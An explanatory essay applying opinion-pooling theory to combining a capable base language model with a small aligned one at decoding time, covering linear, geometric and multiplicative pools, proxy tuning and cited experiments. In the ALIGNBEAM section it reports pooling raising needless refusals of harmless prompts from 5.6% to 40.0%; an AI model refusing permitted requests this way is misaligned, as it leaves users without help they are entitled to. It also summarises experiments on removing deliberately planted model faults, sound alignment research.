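# What opinion pooling theory says about combining an aligned small model with a capable large one

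## Language models as opinions, and the rules for pooling them

Opinion pooling is the problem of merging several probability distributions over the same outcomes into one. For example, three climate scientists might put the chance of a certain rise in temperature at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, while the government that appointed them wants one number. Statisticians have studied the problem since at least 1961, when Mervyn Stone wrote about weighted averages of opinions, and philosophers and economists have since studied it too. Much of the work is axiomatic, meaning that researchers write down properties a good formula should have and then prove which formulas have them.

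The same formulas appear in language model engineering. A developer may have a very capable large model that nobody has trained to behave well, and a small model that behaves well but knows less. Retraining the large model is expensive, so several methods leave both models unchanged and combine their outputs word by word as the text is generated. The combining step is a pooling formula whether or not the engineers had pooling in mind, so the theorems about pooling apply to it. These theorems might show when such a combination keeps the large model's capabilities and the small model's values.

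### What a language model outputs

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. These probabilities are called its next-token distribution. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Picking at random in proportion to the probabilities is called sampling, and always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding.

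The model arrives at the probabilities by way of scores. Each token x gets a logit z(x), which can be any real number, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

P(x) = exp z(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp z(y) over all tokens y.

Taking logarithms gives log P(x) = z(x) − log Z. Since Z is the same for every token, a logit is the token's log probability plus a constant.

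A base model is trained on a very large body of text and continues a text the way similar texts tend to continue, pleasant or not. Developers usually tune it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Here, an "aligned model" is any model that has had this further tuning, however well it worked.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat such distributions as opinions in the pooling sense. They add that a language model acts by choosing tokens, so the same distribution is both its forecast of the text and its policy for producing it. "Opinion" is only a convenient word here, and the mathematics is the same whether or not a model believes anything.

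### Three pooling rules

Let P₁, …, Pₙ be the distributions to combine and P the result. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, compare three families of rule. The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic average,

P(x) = w₁P₁(x) + … + wₙPₙ(x),

with weights that are not negative and add up to one. The geometric pool, which many authors call logarithmic, uses the weighted geometric average instead:

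P(x) ∝ P₁(x)^w₁ · … · Pₙ(x)^wₙ,

again with weights that add up to one. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": compute the right-hand side for every outcome, then divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to one. The multiplicative pool drops the averaging and multiplies,

P(x) ∝ g(x) · P₁(x) · … · Pₙ(x),

where g is a calibrating factor, a positive function that stays fixed whatever the opinions are. In the simplest case g is constant and the pool is just the renormalised product.

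These formulas can be applied during decoding by combining logits. Because exp(z₁ + z₂) = exp z₁ · exp z₂, adding two models' logits and applying the softmax multiplies their probabilities and renormalises the result. This gives the simple multiplicative pool, while averaging the logits gives the geometric pool. With equal weights, the product of n opinions is the geometric pool raised to the power n and renormalised. Both rules therefore rank the tokens identically, so greedy decoding chooses the same token under either, but the sampling probabilities differ because the multiplicative pool is sharper.

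In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) combine reports of 0.3 and 0.8 on a yes/no question and get 0.55 from the equally weighted linear pool, 0.57 from the geometric pool and 0.63 from the plain product. They also prove that all three results exceed one half exactly when the two reports add up to more than one. A benchmark that only counts right and wrong yes/no answers would therefore score the rules equally, even when their probabilities differ.

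The linear and geometric pools also guard against opposite errors. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) derives both by minimising a weighted sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences. The divergence D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) is large when Q gives little probability to something that is likely under P. The linear pool is the distribution P that minimises the weighted sum of D(Pᵢ‖P), so the heavy penalty is for leaving out something that is likely under one member. The geometric pool minimises the weighted sum of D(P‖Pᵢ), which puts the heavy penalty on including something that is unlikely under one member. A builder therefore has some reason to average probabilities if the main concern is losing the large model's good answers, and to average logits if it is letting through answers to which the small model gives almost no probability.

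Koliander and colleagues also define a wider family, P(x) ∝ q(x)^(1 − Σwᵢ) · P₁(x)^w₁ · … · Pₙ(x)^wₙ, where q is a fixed distribution. The weights can be any real numbers, including the negative ones that contrastive decoding requires.

### The axioms

An event E is a set of outcomes, such as all the tokens that would begin a refusal, and its probability is the sum of its members' probabilities. F(P₁, …, Pₙ) denotes the pool. Three of the axioms concern a single moment.

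- *Unanimity preservation.* If all opinions are identical, the pool equals them: F(P, …, P) = P.
- *Zero preservation.* An event to which every opinion gives probability zero gets zero in the pool: if P₁(E) = … = Pₙ(E) = 0, then P(E) = 0.
- *Eventwise independence.* The pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities that the opinions give to that event: P(E) = G(E; P₁(E), …, Pₙ(E)) for some function G. An equivalent form, the marginalisation property, is that merging outcomes into coarser ones before pooling gives the same result as merging them afterwards.

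Two further axioms concern learning from evidence. A likelihood function ℓ represents the evidence by giving each outcome x a positive number ℓ(x), the probability of the evidence if x were the true outcome. Bayes' rule then updates P to the distribution Pˡ, where Pˡ(x) ∝ P(x)ℓ(x).

- *External Bayesianity.* Updating every opinion on the same evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling and then updating: F(P₁ˡ, …, Pₙˡ) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)ˡ.
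- *Individualwise Bayesianity.* Updating one opinion before pooling gives the same result as updating the pool by the same evidence: F(P₁, …, Pᵢˡ, …, Pₙ) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)ˡ.

In a decoder, ℓ could be any score that multiplies token probabilities, such as a classifier's estimate that the text will stay polite. If the pooling rule is externally Bayesian, engineers get the same result whether they apply the classifier to every model before pooling or once to the pool. If the rule is individualwise Bayesian, applying the classifier to just one model before pooling has the same effect as applying it to the pool.

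A small example shows how the rules differ. Two opinions have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for "yes", and the evidence is four times as likely under "yes" as under "no". With equal weights and a constant calibrating factor, all three pools give "yes" a probability of 0.5 before the evidence is applied.

| Rule | Pool, then update | Update both opinions, then pool | Update only the 0.8 opinion, then pool |
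|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Geometric | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Multiplicative | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The geometric pool handles shared evidence correctly but underweights evidence that only one party has. The product gives that private evidence its full weight but counts shared evidence twice. The linear pool handles neither kind of evidence correctly.

An opinion has a veto if, by giving an outcome probability zero, it forces the pooled probability to zero. Any opinion with positive weight has a veto in a product of probabilities, but in a linear pool an opinion has one only if it holds all the weight. In *A theory of Bayesian groups*, Dietrich states the same idea in terms of certain events and calls it "certainty adoption", meaning that an event that is certain to one member is certain to the group.

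A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a raw language model can make a token very unlikely in a product or geometric pool but cannot veto it outright. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million, the plain product multiplies the other model's probability by a millionth before renormalising. An evenly weighted geometric pool multiplies the square root of the other model's probability by a thousandth, also before renormalising, and an evenly weighted linear pool keeps half of the other model's probability. Exact zeros appear when a decoder cuts each distribution down to a shortlist of likely tokens before pooling. If the two shortlists have no token in common, the product is zero for every token and cannot be normalised. Dietrich's theorems exclude this case because, once such profiles are allowed, the only rules that meet any of his Bayesian requirements depend on one member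 alone.

### Which rules satisfy which axioms

For three or more outcomes, and pools in which at least two opinions carry positive weight, the position is as follows.

| Property | Linear | Geometric | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity preservation | yes | yes | no |
| Zero preservation | yes | yes, if a pool exists | yes, if a pool exists |
| Veto for each weighted opinion | no | yes | yes |
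| Eventwise independence | yes | no | no |
| External Bayesianity | no | yes | no |
| Individualwise Bayesianity | no | no | yes |

Behind the linear column stands a theorem that Aczél and Wagner proved in 1980 and McConway in 1981. As Dietrich and List state it, with more than two outcomes the linear pools are the only rules that satisfy both eventwise independence and unanimity preservation. (The original papers assumed zero preservation in place of unanimity. Combined with eventwise independence, either will do.)

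This result is surprising because eventwise independence seems to leave so much freedom. It follows from additivity. If two events E and F exclude each other, their probabilities must add up in the pool as they do in every opinion. The function that pools the probabilities of "E or F", applied to the sums, must therefore equal the function for E plus the function for F. If a third outcome can absorb the leftover probability, the probabilities of E and F can vary freely, and the only bounded functions that meet this condition are weighted sums plus a constant. Unanimity removes the constant and makes the weights total one. With only two outcomes, F is "not E", so there is no third outcome and the argument fails. On a yes/no question, even the geometric pool satisfies eventwise independence, since it depends only on the probabilities of "yes".

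A linear pool has to give each model the same weight for every event. Dietrich and List point out that if the weights differ between events, the pooled probabilities can fail to add up as probabilities must. This rules out something close to what a developer wants, which is to give the large model more weight on matters of skill and the small one more weight on matters of harm.

An example from Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* shows what a rule loses by giving up eventwise independence. Rodrigo gives heavy rain 1/6, light rain 1/3 and no rain 1/2. Stefan gives heavy rain 1/3, light rain 1/6 and no rain 1/2. When the only outcomes are rain and no rain, the evenly weighted geometric pool gives no rain 1/2, as both men do. When heavy and light rain are separate outcomes, it gives no rain about 0.515. Because the men disagree about the kind of rain, the geometric averages for heavy and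 light rain sum to less than 1/2, and renormalising then raises the probability of no rain above 1/2.

This often affects language models, because one answer can have dozens of wordings. If two models refuse a request equally often but phrase their refusals differently, and agree on everything else, their geometric pool will refuse less often than either model does alone. Averaging logits can therefore fail to preserve good behavior that both models share.

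For the geometric pools the central result, which Dietrich and List credit to Genest in 1984, is that they are externally Bayesian and preserve unanimity. The proof takes a few lines. Updating turns each Pᵢ into something proportional to Pᵢℓ. Raise these to their weights and multiply:

(P₁ℓ)^w₁ · … · (Pₙℓ)^wₙ = P₁^w₁ · … · Pₙ^wₙ · ℓ^(w₁ + … + wₙ).

The weights add up to one, so the last factor is ℓ, and the right-hand side is the result of pooling first and updating afterwards. Unanimity follows in the same way, because P^w₁ · … · P^wₙ = P. The geometric pools are not the only rules that satisfy these two axioms, since rules whose weights depend on the opinions in certain systematic ways do too. Koliander and colleagues narrow the set to the geometric pools by also requiring that, up to normalisation, the pooled value at an outcome depend only on the opinions' values at that outcome, through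 the same function for every outcome.

The proof needs the weights to total one, yet Elkin and Pettigrew say that every weighted product is externally Bayesian, whatever its weights add up to. Both claims are right, because they concern different kinds of evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew consider only evidence that excludes some outcomes and leaves the rest untouched, so ℓ is always 0 or 1, and raising either number to a positive power doesn't change it. Dietrich proves the general result that any non-negative weights work for evidence of this kind, as long as one is positive, but that the weights must total one for graded evidence. In decoding, this means a list of banned tokens has the same effect whether it is applied before or after any weighted product that leaves some probability to renormalise, while a graded politeness score does so only if the weights total one.

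Dietrich and List prove that multiplicative pools are the only rules that satisfy the individualwise Bayesian axiom, given that every opinion assigns some probability to every outcome. These pools satisfy it because multiplying one factor by ℓ multiplies the whole product by ℓ. For the converse, let g be the pool of a group whose opinions are all uniform. Any opinion P₁ is a uniform opinion updated with ℓ = P₁, so by the axiom, replacing the first uniform opinion with P₁ multiplies the pool by P₁. Replacing the remaining opinions in the same way gives g · P₁ · … · Pₙ.

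No pooling rule can have every desirable property. Koliander and colleagues list a theorem that the only rules satisfying both eventwise independence and external Bayesianity are dictatorships, in which the pool copies one fixed opinion. Dietrich shows that no rule can satisfy both external and individualwise Bayesianity. These two conflict because evidence that everyone has requires exponents that sum to one, while evidence that only one party has requires every exponent to equal one.

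### Shared or private information

Dietrich and List say that which Bayesian axioms to keep depends on where the opinions came from. Geometric pooling is appropriate if all the opinions rest on the same information and differ only because people interpret it differently. If everyone reaches the same distribution from the same facts, the group has no reason to depart from it. When each opinion rests on private information as well as a shared background, multiplicative pooling is appropriate and preserving unanimity is a mistake. If every expert on a panel has separate evidence that raised a low starting probability to 0.9, all the evidence together supports a figure above 0.9, and a rule that returns 0.9 leaves some of it out.

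Tammet and colleagues test the point in simulations where the correct answer is known. In one, two models start from even odds and see independent evidence, an image and its accompanying text. When both report 0.8, the correct combined probability is 0.94, which the product gives exactly, while the average gives 0.80. When two reports repeat the same evidence, the geometric pool is exact and the product overcounts the evidence. The linear pool, which averages the probabilities, suits uncertainty about which source applies. For example, suppose a question about "Cambridge" is equally likely to mean the English or the American city, and the answer is yes with probability 0.30 on one reading and 0.80 on the other. The correct probability is then 0.55, the average of the two.

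The calibrating factor g ensures that the pool counts shared background only once. Let p, the calibrating distribution, be the opinion everyone held before learning anything privately. If nobody has learned anything, every opinion is still p, and the pool should be p as well. The formula gives g · pⁿ, so g has to be proportional to 1/pⁿ⁻¹. Without this correction, if two people share a starting probability of 0.3 and learn nothing, the normalized product of their opinions is about 0.16. If the starting opinions p₁, …, pₙ differ, Dietrich and List set g ∝ p/(p₁ · … · pₙ), where p is now a starting opinion for the group as a whole, and they suggest using a geometric pool of the individual starting opinions as p. Proxy tuning is a calibrated product of this general kind.

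Language models do not fit this test neatly. Two base models trained on much the same web text seem to share information, which one of them learned from more effectively. An aligned small model also has information from its tuning, which the large base model was not trained on, and that information looks private. Dietrich and List concede that neither rule is right when some information belongs to only part of the group, or when private items are correlated. Tammet and colleagues warn that dividing out a common prior does not correct errors that stem from shared data or a shared architecture. At most, the test suggests averaging the information the models have in common and multiplying in the information that only one of them has.

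### Beliefs and behaviour

All of this assumes that the pool is a belief, which can be accurate or inaccurate. But a decoder also uses the pool to choose its answers. A forecast that gives a dangerous event a probability of 0.1 is a good one if the event happens one time in ten, whereas a decoder that gives a dangerous answer the same probability sends it to one user in ten.

Unanimity preservation is harmless as a rule for belief under shared information, but as a rule for behaviour it guarantees that the pool keeps any flaw common to all the models. The veto looks rash as a rule for belief, though Dietrich defends it by supposing that a rational member who is certain has conclusive evidence. An aligned model may assign near-zero probabilities without such evidence, simply because its tuning rewarded them. A developer may still want the veto because some outputs should not appear. Eventwise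 independence carries over from belief to behaviour better than most of the rules. Dietrich and List defend it partly because it prevents anyone from shifting the group's opinion on one matter by adding others to the agenda. This property is just as welcome in language models, where the chance of a harmful answer should not depend on how many ways there are to word a harmless one.

Lee and colleagues describe the behavioural reading of the linear pool with a term from social choice theory, random dictatorship. Sampling from the pool is equivalent to picking one model at random, with the weights as probabilities, and sampling the token from that model. They also treat the log probability a model assigns to an outcome as its utility, because training maximises log probability. By that measure, a linear pool can never raise one model's utility without lowering another's, whereas a geometric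 pool can raise every model's utility if there are at least three outcomes. This gives some support for averaging logits, but only if one accepts the measure. It treats a base model's high probability for harmful text as a preference to be satisfied, which is not the developer's aim.

### The running example

The decoding methods can be compared on one invented example. A user makes a request with three possible answers. Answer A is skilled and acceptable, B is skilled and harmful, and C is clumsy and harmless. For now, each answer is a single token, so pooling at every step is the same as pooling the probabilities of whole texts. L is the large base model, S is the small base model, and T is the small model after alignment tuning.

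| Model | A: skilled, acceptable | B: skilled, harmful | C: clumsy, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| S | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| T | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.68 |

There are three answers because the theorem on linear pools needs at least three outcomes, and because two answers could not separate skill from harmlessness. L puts 0.90 on the skilled answers, with nearly half of that on the harmful one, B. S is weaker and no safer in how it ranks the skilled answers, since it puts more on B than on A. Tuning moved 0.28 from B, with 0.10 going to A and 0.18 to C, so T is safe and mostly clumsy.

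T gives both A and B less probability than L does, but for different reasons. Its 0.30 for A reflects a small model's limited skill, since S gave A only 0.20, while its 0.02 for B reflects the tuning, since S gave B 0.30. A pooling rule that uses only L and T cannot distinguish limited skill from the effect of tuning.

We measure capability by the ratio of A to C, the two harmless answers, which is five to one in L and less than one to two in T. We measure values by the probability of B, which is 0.40 in L and 0.02 in T. A combination that kept the best of both models would make A about five times as likely as C and give B a probability of around 0.02.

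## Averaging or multiplying the two models directly

The simplest way to combine a capable model with a well-behaved one is to pool the two and use nothing else. In the running example, this means pooling L with T and ignoring S. Equal weights give these results:

| | A: skilled, acceptable | B: skilled, harmful | C: clumsy, harmless | Ratio of A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L alone | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 5.0 |
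| T alone | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.4 |
| Linear pool | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 1.0 |
| Geometric pool | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 1.5 |
| Plain product | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 2.2 |

The geometric pool multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer and takes the square root. This gives 0.387, 0.089 and 0.261, which add up to 0.738. Dividing each by that total gives the row in the table.

No pool comes close to the target, which is for A to be five times as likely as C and for B to be around 0.02. The geometric pool does better than the linear pool on both counts, and the product does better still because it is sharper, making likely answers likelier. Sharpening helps only if the pool already ranks the harmful answer low. With just two possible answers, if both models gave the harmful one 0.6, the geometric pool would keep it at 0.6 and the product would raise it to 0.69. *Temper and Tilt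 Lead to SLOP* (2026), a paper on steering a model with a learned reward score, calls weighted products of this kind "sharpened logarithmic opinion pools" and lets the weights be any real numbers.

### How much harm each pool lets through

Let H be the set of all harmful answers and w the weight on L. The linear pool's harm is exactly the weighted average of the two models' harm:

P(H) = w · L(H) + (1 − w) · T(H).

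This can never fall below w · L(H). At equal weights, half of L(H) remains even if T is perfectly safe. To bring B down to 0.04 in the running example, a developer would have to cut L's weight to about 0.05. The ratio of A to C would then be 0.48, barely better than T's own ratio.

The geometric pool has no such floor, and its harm has an upper bound. Before normalisation, each harmful answer x has the value L(x)^w · T(x)^(1−w). Hölder's inequality, a standard result about sums of products, limits the total of these values over H to L(H)^w · T(H)^(1−w). Dividing by the normaliser Z, which is the total over all answers, gives

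P(H) ≤ L(H)^w · T(H)^(1−w) / Z.

With a single harmful answer, the two sides of the bound are equal, so in the example B gets √(0.40 × 0.02) / 0.738, or 0.12. The bound shows why T's near-zero probabilities matter so much more in a geometric pool than in a linear one. If further tuning cut T's probability for B from 0.02 to 0.0002 and moved the difference to C, B's probability would fall from 0.21 to 0.20 in the linear pool and from 0.12 to about 0.01 in the geometric pool.

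The weak point is Z, which equals one when the models agree completely and shrinks as they disagree, even if only about harmless answers. Suppose two models each assign probability 0.10 to a harmful answer and otherwise refuse. One gives 0.88 to a first wording of the refusal and 0.02 to a second, and the other does the reverse. The geometric average is still 0.10 for the harmful answer but only 0.13 for each wording, so Z is 0.37, and dividing by it raises the pooled probability of the harmful answer to 0.27.

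Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, analyse the equally weighted geometric pool as a means of copyright protection. They split the training data in two so that each copyrighted work appears in only one half, train a model on each half, and pool the two models. They show that Z is one minus the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart the two models' distributions are. They also prove that the pool's Kullback–Leibler divergence from either model is at most −2 log Z, so if the models overlap well, the pool stays close to both.

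In their best case, each model reproduces its own memorised text half the time and otherwise follows a distribution that both share. Because of the veto, the pool never produces either text and matches the shared distribution exactly. This works because only one model has each fault and the models are otherwise the same. L and T meet only part of that condition. The harm comes mostly from L, but the models also differ in how skilled their answers are, and pooling moves the skill level partway towards T's.

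### Disapproval and ignorance

A small model can give an answer a low probability because its tuning discouraged the answer (disapproval) or because the model is too weak to identify the answer as correct (ignorance). A second example involves only ignorance. A sentence needs a rare technical term, and the only alternative is a common word that is wrong. L gives the correct term 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1. The term was very rare in T's training data, so T gives the correct term 0.001 and the wrong one 0.999.

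At equal weights, the geometric pool gives the correct term a probability of about 0.09, and the plain product gives it less than 0.01. The linear pool gives it 0.45, but greedy decoding would still choose the wrong word. The losses compound over a text: if an answer needs three such terms, L alone gets them all right about 73% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the geometric pool.

The developer could make the correct term come out ahead by raising L's weight to about 0.56 in the linear pool or 0.76 in the geometric pool. At those weights, the harmful answer B in the running example gets a probability of 0.23 from the linear pool and 0.24 from the geometric pool. The geometric pool's stronger veto gives no advantage here, because the developer had to weaken it to put the rare term ahead.

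No formula that combines only L and T can solve this in general, because a low probability in T looks the same whether tuning lowered it or it was already low. S would help to tell these cases apart, because it gives the small model's probabilities before tuning. Proxy tuning uses S this way by dividing T by S.

### Experiments with two models

In *Purifying Large Language Models by Ensembling a Small Language Model*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the geometric pool on faults they had planted. They fine-tuned large public models on made-up "copyrighted" code, insulting answers or invented personal details, then averaged each model's logits with those of a smaller model that had not seen the planted data. Some of their results are below, with the small model's own score for comparison.

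| Large and small model | Weight on large | Fault: large alone, pool | Capability: large alone, pool, small alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 13B and 7B | 0.6 | Copying eight tokens in a row: 0.185, 0.024 | Coding problems solved within ten tries: 0.493, 0.485, 0.457 |
| Llama 2 13B and 7B | 0.4 | Match with planted insults: 62.9, 9.9 | Logic questions: 0.403, 0.352, 0.270 |
| Pythia 2.8B and 160M | 0.2 | Leaked personal details: 0.433, 0.063 | Science questions: 0.842, 0.727, 0.663 |

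The faults fall steeply in all three cases, but the pool also loses some of the large model's lead over the small one, and loses more when the small model is further behind. The CodeLlama pool loses about a fifth of that lead. The Pythia pool, whose small model has about a seventeenth as many parameters as the large one, loses nearly two thirds. The rare-term example predicts this pattern.

The planted faults were probably easier to remove than ordinary harmful behaviour. To copy eight tokens in a row, a model has to pick the memorised token eight times, so moderately reducing its probability at each step makes the full sequence much less likely. Also, only the large model had the fault, which is close to the best case that Vyas and colleagues describe. Both effects are weaker for a harmful answer that can be worded in many ways.

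More recently, *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) used a linear pool to increase refusals. It pairs an aligned model of 3 billion parameters with models of 7 to 8 billion, several of which had become less likely to refuse harmful requests after specialist training in medicine, finance or mathematics. The central step is called logit mixing, but the formula averages probabilities. The mixing covers only the start of the answer, usually six tokens, after which the larger model continues alone. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the average refusal rate rose from 38.1% to 91.5%.

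That is a much larger effect than the floor on a linear pool's harm would suggest at equal weights. One reason is that the program starts from the mixture's most probable tokens and extends them greedily instead of sampling. A refusal therefore only has to be the most likely opening, and the larger model then tends to continue it. The mixture also covers only the aligned model's fifty most likely tokens. All other tokens get zero probability, so the aligned model has a veto, which it normally lacks in a linear pool. The method also writes three candidate answers and has another language model pick the safest. When Chawla and colleagues replaced the aligned small model with its untuned version, roughly half of the gain remained, so pooling with an aligned model explains only part of it.

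Accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points on the mathematics and medical tests, as expected when the larger model writes nearly all of the text. The medical model scored just 13.1% before mixing, so its accuracy could not have fallen far. If mixing stops too early, a model can begin a refusal and then give the harmful answer anyway. This happened with the mathematics model, so the researchers had to extend its mixing to twenty tokens.

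The combined model picked up the small model's mistakes as well as its caution. On XSTest, which checks for needless refusals of harmless prompts, the refusal rate for one of the larger models, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from 5.6% to 40.0%. On another test of needless refusals, changing the weight made little difference, which Chawla and colleagues attribute to the small model's calibration. Evidently a model may also refuse because it can't tell a request that sounds alarming from one that is dangerous. The opposite mistake, complying with harmful requests, shows up on WildJailbreak, a collection of more elaborate attacks, where the average refusal rate rose by only 1.5 points, to 21.0%. Presumably the small model often failed to recognise those attacks too.

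### What each pool optimises

The geometric pool G minimises the weighted sum of the divergences D(P‖Pᵢ). A proof by Lee and colleagues shows that, for any candidate P, this sum equals D(P‖G) − log Z. The first term is zero when P is G, so the smallest possible sum is −log Z. The normaliser Z, which weakens the harm bound, therefore also measures how much the models disagree.

The same quantity appears in a result about payments to forecasters. A proper scoring rule pays a forecaster based on the reported probabilities and the outcome, so that honest reports have the highest expected payment. The logarithmic score pays log P(x) when x happens, and the quadratic score pays 2P(x) minus the sum of all the squared probabilities. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) imagine someone who earns such a score for a forecast and has to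 pay each of several experts a weighted share of what that expert's forecast would have earned. The forecast with the highest guaranteed profit is the geometric pool under the logarithmic score and the linear pool under the quadratic score.

For the logarithmic score, the proof is short. Taking logs of the geometric pool gives

log P(x) = w log L(x) + (1 − w) log T(x) − log Z.

The profit is −log Z whichever outcome occurs, and it is positive unless the experts agree. Any other forecast gives some outcome less probability than the geometric pool does, so it earns less if that outcome happens. In the running example, the guaranteed profit is 0.30 with natural logs. Under the quadratic score, the linear pool guarantees a profit of 0.13.

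This guarantee is less attractive to a developer building a decoder than to a forecaster, because the profit is the same for every outcome, including the harmful answer B. It raises B from 0.089, the geometric average of the two models' probabilities, to 0.12.

A developer can still learn from the choice of score, which Neyman and Roughgarden call a value judgement because the logarithmic score treats 0.01 and 0.001 as very different and the quadratic score treats them as nearly the same. For harmful answers the logarithmic score seems right, because one bad answer in a hundred is ten times worse than one in a thousand. For a rare technical term that T barely knows, the difference between 0.01 and 0.001 is mostly noise and better ignored.

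*Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the two rules as cases of the power mean. The power mean of order r raises each probability to the power r, averages the results and takes the r-th root. Order 1 gives the linear pool, and as r approaches 0 the power mean approaches the geometric mean. Very large orders approach the maximum of the probabilities, and very negative ones approach the minimum, which consensus sampling uses. After normalisation, every order from 0 to 1 gives each outcome a log probability at least as high as the average of the models' log probabilities. This holds because a power mean of order 0 or more is never below the geometric mean, and the normaliser is never above one for orders up to 1. The guarantee doesn't extend outside this range, since it can fail for negative orders where the models disagree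 strongly and for orders above 1 where they agree.

They also tested the family on ensembles of ten networks with the same design and training data, which differed only in their random starting points and the sequence of the data. The best order was about 1.4 for classifying everyday images, between 0.3 and 0.5 for skin lesions, and between 0.6 and 1 for film reviews. Neither the linear nor the geometric pool consistently performed better. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reports similarly close results for pairs of language models that forecast events, measured by the Brier score, a squared error for which lower is better. In one group of models, the best linear pair scored 0.102 and the best log-odds pair (a weighted product, when there are two outcomes) scored 0.105, against 0.109 for the benchmark model. In another group, both pairs did slightly worse than the benchmark. The margins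 of error were about 0.01 throughout, so these differences mean little.

These comparisons offer limited guidance for L and T because the theorem only guarantees that the pool does at least as well as its average member. That is a reasonable standard for ten networks of equal quality, but a very low one when one model has much more knowledge than the other. In the rare-term example, the members' average log probability for the correct term corresponds to a probability of 0.03. The geometric pool gives the term 0.09, which satisfies the theorem but is far below the 0.9 that L alone would have given.

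### Whether both models gain

Lee and colleagues, who take a model's own log score as its welfare, judge a pool by whether its members would want to join it. A model gains from a pool P if its expected welfare is higher when P chooses the outcomes than when the model itself does. They show that the gain can be written as

Δᵢ = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − D(P‖Pᵢ),

where H(P) here stands for the entropy of P, a measure of how spread out the distribution is.

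The formula shows why a linear pool can never help one member without hurting another. Mixing different distributions spreads the probability out, so the pool's entropy is higher than the weighted average of the members' entropies. Because the divergences are also never negative, the weighted sum of the gains is below zero, and at least one member must lose.

With only two outcomes, the geometric pool fails as well. If model i gives the first outcome probability xᵢ and the pool gives it x, model i's gain reduces to (x − xᵢ) · log(xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)). The pooled x always lies between the two models' values, so when both models favour the same outcome, the less confident one gains and the more confident one loses. When they favour different outcomes, both lose.

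With three or more outcomes, the geometric pool can benefit every model. Lee and colleagues' proof uses models that share the same most likely outcome but each have a different second most likely one. Suppose two models have the probabilities (0.899, 0.100, 0.001) and (0.899, 0.001, 0.100). Each gives the other's second most likely outcome a probability of only 0.001, so the geometric pool puts 0.98 on the outcome both consider most likely, and both models gain about 0.13.

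But Lee and colleagues also prove that for some sets of models no positive weights work. L and T are such a pair. In the geometric pool, L loses 0.35 and T loses 0.54 at equal weights, and both lose at every other division of the weights. In the equally weighted linear pool they lose more, 0.42 and 0.75 respectively. By this measure, the geometric pool is better for both models, but only because they lose less in it.

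How much weight this deserves depends on whether log score is a sensible measure of welfare. Lee and colleagues support that choice by appealing to the training objective. They also point out that economists commonly aggregate utilities by a weighted sum, and that turning a weighted sum of log probabilities back into a distribution gives exactly the geometric pool.

Training holds the text fixed and changes the model's probabilities to fit it. A proper scoring rule likewise holds the forecaster's belief fixed and makes reporting it honestly the best choice. The welfare measure instead holds the model's probabilities fixed and varies the outcomes, so a model scores highest when its single most probable outcome is produced every time. By this standard, L would gain 0.25 from always answering A, and T would gain 0.32 from always answering C, with no partner involved. So much of the benefit that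 the measure attributes to cooperation may just come from sharper distributions.

The measure also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. In the example where both models gained, suppose the two private choices are different wordings of the same answer. If they are counted as one outcome, the two models have identical opinions and neither gains from pooling. As originally counted, the gain is 0.13 whether the shared favourite is a helpful answer or a dangerous one.

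Log score also repeats the confusion between disapproval and ignorance. It ranks C as the outcome T values most because T gives it a probability of 0.68, but S already gave C 0.50, and much of T's clumsiness comes from its being a small model. If T has anything like a preference, it is better to look for it in what tuning changed, which requires comparing T with S.

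## Proxy tuning: adding what a small model learned in tuning

Proxy tuning uses S to isolate what tuning changed. At each step the program adds T's logits to L's, subtracts S's and applies the softmax. Adding logits multiplies probabilities and subtracting logits divides them, so the result is

P(x) ∝ L(x) · T(x) / S(x).

The ratio T(x)/S(x) measures how far tuning moved the small model on token x. If tuning doubled a token's probability, the rule doubles the token's weight in L. If tuning left a token alone, its weight in L stays the same. The logarithm of this ratio also has a reading as a reward, on which emulated fine-tuning builds. In the running example the rule gives these results:

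| | A: skilled, acceptable | B: skilled, harmful | C: clumsy, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Ratio T/S | 1.50 | 0.07 | 1.36 |
| L × T/S | 0.750 | 0.027 | 0.136 |
| After renormalising | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

A is now 5.5 times as likely as C, and B has a probability of 0.03. The targets were a ratio of 5 and a probability of about 0.02. No pool of L and T alone came near both targets.

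The products in the third row add up to 0.913. This sum is the normaliser Z, which is the average of the ratio T/S weighted by L's probabilities. An answer therefore loses probability only if its ratio is below Z. B's ratio is far below Z, so B falls from 0.40 to 0.03.

The formula comes from *DExperts* (2021), in which Liu, Sap and colleagues tuned two small models, an "expert" on online comments that human raters found harmless and an "anti-expert" on comments they found toxic. They multiplied the large model's probabilities by the ratio of the expert's probabilities to the anti-expert's, raised to a power that set the strength of the adjustment. With GPT-2 Large as the large model, they sampled 25 continuations of each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 52% to 13%, but the text became somewhat less fluent. The smallest pair of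 expert and anti-expert did as well as the largest.

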